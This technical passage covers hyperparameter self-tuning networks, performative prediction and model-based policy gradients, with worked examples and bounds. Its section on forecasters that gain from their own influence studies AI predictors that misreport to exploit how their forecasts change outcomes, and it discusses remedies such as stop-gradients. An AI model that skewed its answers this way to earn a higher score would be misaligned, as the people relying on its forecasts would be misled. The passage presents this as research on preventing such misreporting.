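The perturbations supply the variation needed to estimate a slope. Without them, the hypernetwork would have to produce good weights only at λ itself, and any slope would fit, as it did for the agent that always played q = 0.3. If the perturbations are too wide, a linear function can't follow the curve of the true response, and its slope is wrong. MacKay and colleagues also tune the width automatically. Minimising the validation loss alone would shrink the perturbations to nothing, so they add a term that rewards wider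 perturbations. Bian and Xie describe a similar limit for networks fitted to the points an optimiser has visited. Such a network is reliable only within a bounded neighbourhood, and its error does not vanish as the neighbourhood shrinks.

STNs beat the usual search methods in two tests. MacKay and colleagues used STNs to tune seven hyperparameters of a language model on the Penn Treebank, a small text collection, and reached a test perplexity of 67.68 (lower is better). Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores to choose the next setting, reached 69.29, and random search reached 81.46. STNs also tuned 15 hyperparameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and reached a test loss of 0.576, against 0.651 for Bayesian optimisation.

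Part of the advantage comes from changing the hyperparameters during training. When MacKay and colleagues tuned a single dropout rate, the STN reached a validation perplexity of 82.58, while the best fixed rate, 0.68, gave 85.83. An ordinary network that followed the STN's schedule reached 82.87, so the schedule accounts for most of the gain. But a network trained throughout at the schedule's final rate, 0.78, did worse than both, at 89.65. The outer loop follows a local derivative as the weights change and never compares whole runs, so the rate it ends on may not work well as a fixed rate.

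### How one training step creates a false slope

Bae and Grosse (2020), in *Δ-STN*, found that an STN can acquire a wrong slope in its first training step. Leaving aside the layer structure, its hypernetwork is r̂(λ) = Φλ + φ₀, where Φ holds the slopes. Let g_T be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to Φ is g_T λᵀ. One step from Φ₀, with hyperparameters λ₀ and learning rate α, therefore gives

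Φ₁ = Φ₀ − α g_T λ₀ᵀ.

The step improves the weights, but part of the improvement goes into Φ, as though a change in λ had caused it. If g_V is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the new weights, and the direct term is zero, the estimated derivative becomes

dL_V/dλ = Φ₁ᵀ g_V = Φ₀ᵀ g_V − α (g_T · g_V) λ₀.

Early in training, most changes that lower the training loss also lower the validation loss, so g_T · g_V is positive. Gradient descent subtracts the derivative, so the last term adds a positive multiple of λ₀ to λ, which moves the hyperparameters away from zero whether or not larger values help. Bae and Grosse found that this effect was sometimes very strong and led to absurd settings early in training.

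An invented example isolates the slope error. The training and validation losses are both ½(w − 1)², so the hyperparameter λ has no effect and the true slope is zero. The starting values are λ = 2, Φ = 0 and φ₀ = 0, with α = 0.1. The weight is 0 and its gradient is −1, so one step gives Φ = 0.2 and φ₀ = 0.1, and the weight becomes 0.5. The level error falls from 1 to 0.5, but the slope error rises from 0 to 0.2. The estimated derivative is then 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1, so descent raises λ. If λ starts at −2 instead, the derivative is +0.1, and descent lowers λ further.

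The perturbations correct the slope, but slowly. If λ stays at 2 and the perturbations have a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight is within about 0.003 of its best value after ten average steps. Φ is then 0.4 and takes roughly 3,500 more steps to halve. The slope changes slowly because λ is large compared with its variation, which makes the loss steep in the direction that changes the weight and almost flat in the direction that changes only the slope. The first curvature is about 2,500 times the second.

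### Repairing the slope

Bae and Grosse's first repair is to centre the hypernetwork on the current hyperparameters:

r̂(λ) = w₀ + Θ(λ − λ₀).

w₀ denotes the current weights and Θ the slope. At λ₀ + ε, the gradient with respect to Θ is g_T εᵀ, so a step with ε = 0 leaves Θ unchanged. In the invented example, Θ now stays at zero on average while w₀ is trained, and the ratio of curvatures falls to 100.

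The second repair gives the weights and the slope separate objectives. An STN trains both under perturbation, which can bias them. For the earlier loss, ½(w − 1)² + ½λw², at λ = 1 with perturbations of standard deviation 0.5, the STN objective has its minimum at a weight of 0.533 and a slope of −0.267, whereas the correct values are 0.5 and −0.25. Bae and Grosse train the weights w₀ at the unperturbed λ₀, as in an ordinary network, and use perturbations only to train the slope Θ. This recovers both correct values exactly in the example.

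The third repair linearises the network. Large perturbations change the weights enough that the network's outputs change nonlinearly, and an STN flattens the slope of its response function to reduce the resulting loss. But the outer loop uses only the slope at λ₀, which depends on infinitesimal changes. Bae and Grosse therefore replace the network's output with its first-order approximation around w₀ when they train Θ. The method with all three repairs is called the Δ-STN.

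They also proved that training Θ in this way recovers the true response Jacobian when L_T is quadratic in w and λ together. Suppose that L_T contains the terms ½wᵀAw + wᵀBλ, with A positive definite, and that ε is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² in each direction. Substituting w = w₀ + Θε and λ = λ₀ + ε, then averaging, removes every term with a single ε. The terms that still contain Θ are

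½σ² tr(ΘᵀAΘ) + σ² tr(ΘᵀB).

Setting their derivative, σ²(AΘ + B), to zero gives Θ = −A⁻¹B, which is the Jacobian from the implicit function theorem. Since w₀ does not appear in this solution, the slope is exact even if the weights are badly wrong.

MacKay and colleagues had already proved that an STN recovers the Jacobian in the quadratic case if training reaches the minimum of its joint objective. The slopes can still be wrong before training reaches that minimum. The proof also doesn't cover weight decay, where λ multiplies w² and makes the loss cubic. This is why the STN objective can settle on the wrong values even in such a simple example.

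### Tests of the repairs

The most direct evidence comes from linear regression and linear networks, where Bae and Grosse could calculate the best hyperparameters exactly. The Δ-STN got closer to these values than the STN did, and got there faster. On the regression datasets where the STN's hyperparameters spiked early in training, centring alone removed the spikes, as expected from the algebra.

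Bae and Grosse then tuned between 3 and 26 hyperparameters on larger networks. The results below are test losses, except for the last row, which is test perplexity. The centred STN has the first two repairs but not the linearisation.

| Task and network | Random search | Bayesian optimisation | STN | Centred STN | Δ-STN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
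| FashionMNIST clothing, small convolutional | 0.214 | 0.215 | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.209 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.671 | 0.598 | 0.488 | 0.450 | 0.446 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.595 | 0.446 | 0.354 | 0.321 | 0.296 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.298 | 0.267 | 0.312 | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| Penn Treebank, LSTM | 81.46 | 69.29 | 67.78 | 66.67 | 66.26 |

The original STN did worse than random search on ResNet18 and FashionMNIST, while the Δ-STN did best on every task. On ResNet18, the Δ-STN reached 92.55% test accuracy and the STN reached 90.16%. The first two repairs account for more than half of the improvement in every row. However, these losses are only indirect evidence about slopes. Training w₀ without perturbations also makes its updates less noisy, which could help even if the slope were no better.

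### Fitting the response and fitting its derivative

Fitting a response function and fitting its derivative are different training goals, and they can compete. *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) notes that data with derivatives take more resources to produce. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) examines the trade-off under a fixed budget, where each gradient component counts the same as one function value. In its noise-free test, using more of the budget for gradients made the predicted values worse. The only benefit was a lower chance of large errors in the combined measure of values and slopes.

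Some recent methods still learn the response itself. *Hyper-VIB* (2025), for example, uses a layer-wise hypernetwork to tune a trade-off in a communications system. Others learn the quantity that the outer derivative needs. An early example, *Online Hyperparameter Meta-Learning with Hypergradient Distillation* (2021), fitted a low-compute substitute for the whole response term. Bohne, Petrulionyte and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Stationary Functional Bilevel Optimization*, train one network on the inner problem and a second on the product of the inverse curvature and the outer gradient. Each network has its own objective and its own term in their bound on the derivative's error, so a poor fit by the second network is visible even when the first fits well.

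Other work returns to the exact formula and reduces the computation it needs. Liao and colleagues approximate each layer's curvature by combining two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, they invert two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 instead of one of a million by a million. Their method consistently outperformed differentiation through a few training steps on tasks that included cleaning the training data for BERT, a language model.

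An exact derivative can still be useless if the true response is rough. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) differentiates through an entire training run instead of using a learned response function. Its algorithm saves a few intermediate states and recomputes the rest, so a run of 1,000 steps might need about 30 saved states and four times the training computation. The algorithm works for models with billions of parameters, but with standard training procedures the derivatives were often infinite and generally did not help in choosing settings. Engstrom and colleagues had to redesign the training so that its results changed more smoothly with the settings. This let them find a learning-rate schedule for CIFAR-10 that matched the best from a grid search.

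In one setting, the learned functions need accurate values but not accurate slopes. El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, study problems where the inner and outer objectives are both least-squares regressions. The inner network predicts a quantity whose formula contains the outer variables, so the programmer can differentiate that formula directly. The outer derivative then needs only two fitted functions, the inner prediction and an ordinary regression for the outer target. El Khoury and colleagues proved that with accurate fits, enough steps and large enough batches, the method comes close to a stationary point, where the true derivative is zero. The inner fit has to be accurate for every value of the outer variables, but slope error doesn't enter the bound because the method never differentiates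 a learned function with respect to those variables.

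## Fitting how a population responds to a deployed model

A bank's applicants and a website's visitors have no known training loss, so a modeller has to deploy models to learn how these people respond. Performative prediction is the study of such cases, in which deploying a model changes the data it then has to fit.

The survey *Performative Prediction* traces the idea to economics. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so become inaccurate. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, replied that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in 2020.

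### Optimal models and stable models

Write θ for the parameters of the deployed model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows its deployment, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here the deployed model is the policy, even when it makes predictions, and the population is the predictor. Risk replaces reward, so lower is better.

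The performative optimum is the θ with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable point is a θ that minimizes average loss on D(θ) with that distribution held fixed, so retraining on current data would not change it. If the functions are smooth and neither point is at the edge of the allowed range, the total derivative is zero at the optimum and the direct term is zero at the stable point. Stable models correspond to ratifiable policies.

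Suppose a seller charges a price θ and average demand is 10 − 2θ. A seller who treats demand as fixed will keep raising the price until it reaches the stable point, θ = 5, where average sales and revenue are zero. Revenue peaks at θ = 2.5, where it is 12.5. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) showed that the stable point is twice the optimum in every one-parameter problem of this linear form. It also showed that a modeller who retrains fully after each deployment can jump between the two ends of the range forever.

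Retraining converges when the population's response is weak enough. Suppose the loss curves upwards in θ by at least c, its gradient changes by at most b per unit of change in a data point, and D(θ) moves by at most ε per unit of change in θ. If ε < c/b, repeated retraining approaches a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εb/c. According to the survey, a modeller can confirm stability from current data by checking whether another model would fit them better, but such data are generally not enough to confirm optimality.

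### Slopes from past deployments

Izzo and colleagues introduced performative gradient descent (PerfGD), which adds the response term to ordinary retraining. It assumes that the data come from a known family of distributions whose parameter f(θ) depends on the model in an unknown way. For example, the data might be normally distributed with fixed variance σ² and mean f(θ).

After each deployment, the program estimates f(θ) from the new data, in this example by taking their average. It obtains the direct term by averaging the gradient of the loss over the same data. To find the slope, it computes how θ and the estimate of f differed between each of the last H deployments and the current one, then finds the matrix df/dθ that best turns the differences in θ into the differences in f. H has to be at least the number of parameters. The response term is then

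E[ℓ(z; θ) · (df/dθ)ᵀ(z − f(θ))/σ²],

which the program also estimates by averaging over the data. The factor (z − f)/σ² measures how much likelier a data point becomes as the mean rises. The first H steps use only the direct term, since there is no history to learn from yet.

PerfGD takes the direct term from real data, so errors in its estimates of f matter mainly through their effect on the estimated slope. As in the Newcomb game, the slope error is at most 2δ/h + Mh/2, where δ is the largest error in the estimates of f and M is the largest absolute value of f's second derivative. The optimiser's steps determine h, the distance between two successive deployments. Near the optimum the gradient shrinks, so the steps become shorter and the 2δ/h term grows. Izzo and colleagues therefore stop the algorithm when the gradient falls below a threshold proportional to δ^(1/5). Reducing δ tenfold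 lowers that threshold by only about 37%.

The tests of PerfGD used simulated populations with normally distributed data. In a spam-filtering problem, where spammers adjusted their emails to the filter, PerfGD's risk was about 9% lower than that of gradient steps on the direct term alone. In a regression problem whose stable point lay far from the optimum, its risk was less than a tenth as high. In these tests the mean of the data responded linearly to the model, which is the easiest case for estimating a slope from differences.

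Real populations also take time to respond. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) lets the current mean depend on both the deployed model and the previous mean, m_t = F(θ_t, m_{t−1}). If A is the derivative of F with respect to θ and B is its derivative with respect to the previous mean, the long-run slope is (I − B)⁻¹A. If people move a fifth of the way to their final behaviour each month, B is 0.8 and A is a fifth of the long-run slope, so looking only at the first month would underestimate the response by a factor of five. The paper's algorithm estimates A and B from past deployments and calculates the long-run slope without waiting for people's behaviour to settle.

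The algorithm adds random noise to its steps so that past deployments vary in every direction, which makes it possible to estimate the slope. For a neural network with millions of parameters, this would take far too many deployments. When people respond to something simpler than the parameters, such as a credit score, Izzo and colleagues suggest estimating only the response to the score and using backpropagation to compute the derivative of the score with respect to the parameters.

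### Plug-in performative optimization

Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, fit the whole response instead of its slope near the current model. Their method has three steps:

1. Deploy n models, with parameters drawn at random from a widely spread distribution, and record a data point after each deployment.
2. Choose a family of response models D_β and fit β to the n pairs of parameters and data.
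3. Find the θ with the lowest risk under the fitted response. This takes computation but no further deployments.

The family in step 2 can be very simple. In one common model, people with features x₀ change them to the x that maximises their score θ·x minus a penalty of ‖x − x₀‖²/(2β). Everyone then moves by βθ, so the modeller only has to estimate β.

Lin and Zrnic expect the chosen family to be wrong, and they bound the consequences. Let β* be the value that the fit would reach with unlimited data. The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all θ, between the true risk and the risk under β*. The statistical error is the largest gap between the risk under β* and the risk under the β that the modeller actually fitted. If θ̂ is the plug-in choice and θ* the performative optimum, then

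PR(θ̂) − PR(θ*) ≤ 2 · (misspecification error + statistical error).

To prove the bound, let E be the sum in brackets, so that the fitted model's estimate of any risk is off by at most E. The true risk of θ̂ is at most E above its estimate. That estimate is no higher than the estimate for θ*, which is itself at most E above the true risk of θ*. The difference on the left-hand side, called the excess risk, is therefore at most 2E.

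This bound contains no slope because step 3 chooses between policies by comparing them under the fitted response, as in the Newcomb game. If the modeller uses gradient descent for step 3 and it stalls where the estimated risk is δ above its minimum, the bound grows by at most δ.

For well-behaved fits, the statistical error shrinks like 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and depends on the number of parameters in β, not on the complexity of the risk. Bandit methods, by comparison, explore by deploying models and assume only that similar models draw similar responses. Their excess risk has no misspecification error, but Lin and Zrnic cite a rate of n^(−1/(d+1)) for a model with d parameters. With one parameter, the two rates are the same. With ten, halving the plug-in method's statistical error takes about four times as many deployments, while halving a bandit method's excess risk takes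 about 2,000 times as many.

Their simulations are consistent with this. In one, with 5 or 10 parameters, the data's response to the model was linear plus a quadratic term of adjustable size, while the plug-in method fitted a purely linear response. The method's excess risk fell quickly towards zero when there was no quadratic term, but levelled off quickly at a positive value when there was one. PerfGD and a derivative-free search improved slowly, and naive retraining soon settled on a suboptimal model.

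In the other simulation, people changed five features to raise their scores. The fitted model assumed that the penalty for changing a feature grew with the square of the change, while the true exponent was 2, 2.5 or 3. The plug-in method again approached the optimum when the true exponent was 2 and a suboptimal model otherwise. The experimenters chose these errors, so the results illustrate the bound but don't show how wrong such models are about real people.

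### When a fitted response is worse than none

Lin and Zrnic illustrate misspecification with a biased coin, and the example is simple enough to solve completely. A forecaster announces a number θ between 0 and 1, and the coin then lands heads with probability

p(θ) = 0.5 + μθ + ηθ².

The loss is the squared error, (z − θ)², where z is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Averaging over the two outcomes gives PR(θ) = p(θ)(1 − 2θ) + θ², and the total derivative is

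2(θ − p(θ)) + (1 − 2θ) · p′(θ).

The direct term comes first. It is zero when θ = p(θ), so a stable forecast is one that comes true.

The modeller fits the straight line 0.5 + βθ to forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, least squares gives β* = μ + 0.75η, and the plug-in forecast is (1 − β*)/(2 − 4β*). Lin and Zrnic consider only positive η, but a negative η can also give valid probabilities. The table shows one case with positive η and one with negative η, with the excess risk in brackets.

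| Forecast | μ = 0.2, η = 0.1 | μ = 0.4, η = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Performative optimum | 1 (0) | 0.590 (0) |
| Plug-in | 0.806 (0.0053) | 0.563 (0.0009) |
| Stable point | 0.683 (0.016) | 0.596 (0.000045) |
| Fitted slope, observed response | 0.818 (0.0045) | 0.606 (0.0003) |

When μ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, ignoring the response gives a much worse forecast. At the stable point the true slope is 0.34, so the response term is about −0.12, and the risk is so flat that the forecast has to move to 1 before the total derivative reaches zero. The fitted line's slope, 0.275, is too low but has the right sign. At the plug-in forecast, the line is within half a percentage point of the true probability.

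In the other case, the true probability rises until θ = 0.5 and then falls. Near the optimum its slope is about −0.07, so the response term is small and dropping it does almost no harm. The fitted line has a slope of +0.1, which is further from the true slope than the zero a stop-gradient would impose.

But most of the plug-in method's loss comes from level error. At the method's chosen forecast of 0.5625, the fitted probability is 0.556 and the true probability is 0.598. This gap shifts the direct term by about +0.084, while the slope error shifts the response term by about −0.019. The fitted model therefore gives a total derivative of zero where the true value is −0.066. Retraining avoids the level error because it uses the coin's actual frequency.

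The last row of the table combines the fitted slope with the observed frequency. This helps in both cases and removes about two thirds of the plug-in method's excess risk in the second. In the second case, its risk is still higher than the stable point's, because using a slope with the wrong sign is worse than using no slope.

The general bound does not show which method will perform best. For misspecification errors of 0.025 and 0.1, it limits the plug-in method's excess risk to 0.05 and 0.2. The actual excess risk is about a tenth of the limit in one case and less than a two-hundredth in the other.

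A confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem either. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) derives the large-sample distributions of retrained and plug-in estimates, for one modeller or for several whose models affect each other's data, such as competing banks. Under the paper's conditions, the estimators have the smallest possible asymptotic variance, but the plug-in interval is centred on the optimum under the best-fitting response β*. For the coin with μ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, a 95% interval from 10,000 deployments and a least-squares fit would run from about 0.77 to 0.84, and more data would narrow it around the wrong value, since the true optimum is 1.

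### Forecasters that gain from their own influence

In the first coin example, the optimal forecast gives heads a probability of 100%, but heads then comes up 80% of the time. The stable forecast is 68%, which matches how often heads comes up once that forecast is made. Anyone who wants to rely on the forecast would prefer the stable one, although its average loss is higher.

In 2023, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied this conflict with a view to AI systems that only answer questions. Such systems might be safer than ones that act, but published answers can still change the world. A proper scoring rule is a reward that gives a forecaster no reason to misreport when the forecast has no influence, and the negative of squared error is one. For a yes-or-no event, every differentiable proper scoring rule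 has an average score of G(θ) + g(θ)(p − θ), where G is convex and g is its derivative. If p depends on θ, the total derivative is

g′(θ)(p(θ) − θ) + g(θ) · p′(θ).

The direct term is zero at a fixed point, which is a forecast that comes true. The response term remains unless the forecast has no influence at that point or g is zero there. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the score-maximising forecast has zero probability of being an interior fixed point.

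Setting the total derivative to zero gives the size of the misreport: θ − p(θ) = p′(θ) · g(θ)/g′(θ). For squared error this is p′(θ) · (θ − ½). For the coin, p′(1) = 0.4, so the forecast θ = 1 is too high by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Choosing a rule with a small g/g′ reduces the misreport given by the formula. If g(θ) = e^(kθ), the ratio is 1/k everywhere, so a large enough k makes the misreport as small as desired. But the penalty for a given small error is proportional to e^(kθ). With a slope of 0.4, keeping misreports below 0.01 takes k = 40, and an error near 2/3 is penalized nearly 800 times as much as the same error near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that achieves such accuracy is similarly unbalanced. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

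They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with a quadratic score, using random linear responses. Of 1,000 runs, 948 finished within the time limit. The Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.100, and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of runs. A distance of 0.1 could mean that two of the probabilities are each wrong by 7 percentage points. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.152 from the fixed point. The runs suggest that misreporting isn't confined to contrived cases, although the responses were arbitrary matrices and a real forecaster's influence might be much weaker.

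### Holding the response fixed

The alternative is to keep an ordinary scoring rule and apply a stop-gradient to p(θ). This leaves only the direct term, g′(θ)(p(θ) − θ), which is zero only at fixed points if g′ is positive. Treutlein and Hudson proved that small gradient steps converge to a nearby fixed point if the slope of the response there is below 1. They compare the result to a ratifiable decision by an agent that considers only the causal effects of its forecast and does not count p(θ) among them.

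A newspaper's forecast of a bank run, another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, shows what is at stake. Readers withdraw their money if they expect a run, and the probability of one is

p(θ) = θ − 1.5(θ − 0.1)(θ − 0.6)(θ − 0.9).

A forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would make a run that likely. A forecast of 100% gets the best quadratic score, even though it makes a run only 94.6% likely, because a near-certain event is easy to predict. Gradient steps with the response held fixed lead to 10% from any starting point below 60%, and to 90% from any starting point above it. Both forecasts are accurate, but the starting point determines whether the bank will probably survive.

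A stop-gradient removes the forecaster's incentive to choose among fixed points for the sake of the score. The main limit of this remedy is that it doesn't make the forecaster choose a good fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson think forecasts are safer still when they are about things the forecaster can't influence.

The remedy also depends on how training computes the gradient. Treutlein and Hudson point out that the response term returns if training uses a policy gradient or learns a table of scores for different forecasts. A policy gradient dropped this term in Newcomb's problem because the forecaster responded to the agent's action probabilities, and the sampled action had no effect on the boxes. Here, the public responds to the published forecast, which is itself the sampled action, so a method that reinforces high-scoring forecasts also credits them for their influence. To remove that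 credit, the program has to differentiate the score with the observed outcome held constant. Even then, a hyperparameter search that keeps the learning algorithm with the best total score would favour algorithms that exploit their influence.

A prediction market can produce a similar effect without a stop-gradient. If the public responds to the average forecast, a trader with a share w of the market has only w times the influence of a sole forecaster, and gains proportionally less from misreporting. If all the traders are small, their forecasts end up close to a fixed point.

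Sometimes no fixed point exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. In its simplified model, distancing always prevents the wave, and without distancing the wave always comes, so every forecast is wrong. A forecaster can still correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, because the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision. Boeken and colleagues proved that, if only the causal diagram is known, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the conditions stated in the forecast block every path from forecast to outcome.

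Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward it, because the forecast still affects which condition comes about. One solution is to score the forecast using an unbiased estimate of the gap between it and the probabilities it produces. For a yes-or-no event that happens twice independently under the same forecast θ, with outcomes z₁ and z₂ (1 for yes, 0 for no), one such score is −(θ − z₁)(θ − z₂). Its average is −(θ − p(θ))², where p(θ) is the probability of a yes under that forecast. This average is highest, at zero, at every fixed point, where θ = p(θ), so a forecaster that follows the score's total derivative has no incentive to leave a fixed point or to favor one over another. The second outcome is hard to get, since a particular election or bank run happens only once.

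### Performative reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy also affects which situations the agent encounters, which makes stability harder to reach. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode, in an environment that responds to the policy drawn. Farina and Perdomo had shown that for supervised models, such mixtures can be stable on average however abruptly the population responds. Mandal proves that this result does not hold in reinforcement learning when the transition probabilities respond to the policy.

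The result depends on two definitions of stability. A mixture is globally stable if no alternative policy would earn more, on average, in the environments that the mixture's policies produce. This comparison leaves out the response term because it does not evaluate the alternative in the environment that the alternative itself would produce. Local stability compares the values of actions state by state, and weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it instead of how often the alternative would. For a single policy, local stability means that the direct term gives no direction of improvement.

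Mandal's algorithm shifts probability in each state towards actions with higher values, and makes larger shifts in states that the current policy visits often. After T deployments, its distance from local stability is of order 1/√T, even if the response is discontinuous. But Mandal also constructed a chain of states where exact local stability is possible and every mixture stays a fixed distance from global stability. Local stability can hold without global stability because it gives almost no weight to poor choices in states that the deployed policy almost never reaches, yet a policy that did reach those states might earn much more by choosing well there.

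Approximate global stability is possible if the transition probabilities vary only within a range of size r. The remaining gap is then at most of order γr/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. No algorithm that learns only from its own trajectories can guarantee a gap below order γr/(1 − γ). The two expressions differ by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.9, so the best achievable gap is still uncertain.

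Chen and Huang's method instead aims for the optimum, by comparing the returns of slightly altered policies. The error in its derivative is of order e/δ + δ plus sampling noise, where e is the error in measuring each return and δ is the size of the alteration. PerfGD has the same trade-off between long and short steps. Getting within ε of the optimum takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ policy evaluations, so ten times the precision takes about 10,000 times as many.

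Chen and Huang's guarantee also requires a bonus for random behaviour that is large relative to the strength of the environment's response. Under that condition, any policy where the total derivative offers no improvement is optimal for the objective that includes the bonus, but it may not earn the most reward. In their simulation, the method still earned more reward than repeated retraining, not counting the bonus.

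## Backpropagating through a learned world model

A robot can practise without wearing out its hardware by using a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes three ways to learn a policy with such a model. The first adds the model's imagined transitions to the agent's real data. The second trains the agent on imagined trajectories together with a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. The third backpropagates the reward of an imagined trajectory through the model to the policy's parameters. This last method avoids much of the sampling noise of ordinary policy gradients, but according to the survey it is highly sensitive to the model's accuracy.

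### The chain rule over time

Let f be the transition function, so that s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), and let the policy choose a_t = π(s_t; θ). Differentiating with respect to θ gives

ds_{t+1}/dθ = M_t · ds_t/dθ + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂θ), where M_t = ∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s).

The last term in the first equation is the effect of θ on the current action. The term before it carries forward the effects of earlier actions. Multiplying a small change in one state by M_t gives the resulting change in the next state, including the effect of the policy's reaction. The derivative of total reward with respect to θ is the sum over time of dr/ds_t · ds_t/dθ. Westenbroek, Levy and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models*, write the derivative in this form and then replace the derivatives of f with those of a model.

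If transitions are random, the program computes the next state as a mean plus a standard deviation times a random number, and holds that number fixed while differentiating. This is called reparameterization.

An action's effect on the state n steps later contains n − 1 factors of M, so errors in M compound. Suppose a one-unit change to an action shifts the next state by 1, and each later step multiplies the shift by 1.1 in the true dynamics but by 1.15 in the model. Ten steps after the action, the true shift is 2.4 and the model's is 3.5. After thirty steps, they are 15.9 and 57.6, so an error of under 5% in one derivative has grown to more than 250%.

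Errors in the model's predicted values also matter, because they make the imagined state drift away from the real one. Unless the system is linear, the model's derivatives are then evaluated at the wrong state.

### How far ahead to imagine

Clavera, Fu and Abbeel (2020), in *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic*, stop the imagined trajectory after H steps and let a critic Q̂ estimate the rest. The policy maximises the average of

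r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + … + γ^{H−1} r(s_{H−1}) + γ^H Q̂(s_H, a_H),

where γ is the discount factor. With H = 0 the method doesn't use the model to train the policy, and with a very large H it hardly uses the critic. The paper bounds the average error in the policy's gradient by

c₁(H) · ε_f + c₂(H) · ε_Q.

The term ε_f is the largest gap, over the steps of the trajectory, between the model's derivatives at the imagined state and action and the true derivatives at the real ones. The term ε_Q is the same gap for the critic at step H. Both are slope errors with respect to states and actions, not the policy. The proof gives c₂(H) = (γK)^H, while c₁(H) grows roughly like (γKL)^H. K and L depend on how sensitive the model and the policy are to their inputs.

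Clavera and colleagues measured the gradient error directly on a double integrator, essentially a mass that the agent pushes along a line. With a quadratic cost and a linear policy, they could calculate the true gradient. With the true dynamics, the error came only from the critic, whose weight γ^H shrinks as the horizon H grows. With learned dynamics, the error first fell as H grew, because the model's derivatives were more accurate than the critic's, and then rose as model errors compounded, so an intermediate horizon was best. The bound could in principle locate that horizon, but the errors are hard to measure, so Clavera and colleagues treat H as a setting to tune.

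The gradients were still useful. In half-cheetah, a simulated running task, the method learned a near-optimal policy in just over 50 trials, while earlier model-based methods needed at least twice as many. Setting H to 0 made performance much worse.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods*, bound the bias, which they define as the distance between the true gradient and the average of its estimates. For an imagined trajectory of h steps, the bound is of order

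κκ′h² · (1 − γ^h)/(1 − γ) · Λ₁^h · ε_f + κ′hγ^{3h}/(1 − γ)² · Λ₂^h · ε_v.

In this bound, ε_f is the largest average error, over the h steps, in the derivatives of one state with respect to the previous state and action. ε_v is the error in the critic's derivatives, rescaled to be comparable to a one-step error. κ and κ′ measure the mismatch between the states where episodes start and the states the policy visits. Λ₁ and Λ₂ are products of Lipschitz constants, which limit how much the output of the real dynamics, the model or the policy can change per unit change in input. The bound replaces any Lipschitz constant below 1 with 1, so smoothness can prevent exponential growth but can't produce exponential decay.

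If none of these constants exceeds 1 and γ is close to 1, the best imagination length h is proportional to ε_v/(ε_f + ε_v) and to the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The best h is therefore longer when the model is more accurate and shorter when the critic is more accurate.

The variance bound also grows exponentially with h when the model and policy are not smooth, and in the experiments variance did more damage than bias. Zhang and colleagues controlled the variance by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. This allowed longer trajectories to work, whereas training without it became unreliable at 10 imagined steps on a simulated two-legged walker and at 15 on a one-legged hopper. The smoothed models had more gradient bias in a simulator where the researchers could calculate the true derivatives, but the agents trained on them still performed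 better.

### Using real states and training for the gradient

A small error in the model's slope with respect to the action can reverse the policy gradient. *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a one-dimensional task where the agent must drive the state to zero. In a version with simple numbers, let the next state be s + a and the policy be a = θs, so that θ = −1 is optimal. At θ = −0.95, the agent removes 95% of the deviation in each step and should push slightly harder. A model that overestimates the effect of actions by 10% predicts that the agent overshoots, so its gradient favours pushing less. Training inside this model converges to θ ≈ −0.91.

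Taking the model's derivatives along real trajectories corrects this error. This evaluates the reward's derivative dr/ds_t at the real state, which has not overshot, so the gradient has the right sign at θ = −0.95. The gradient reaches zero at θ = −1, where the real state is zero after one step. As in the Newcomb game, using real outcomes removes the level error and leaves only the slope error.

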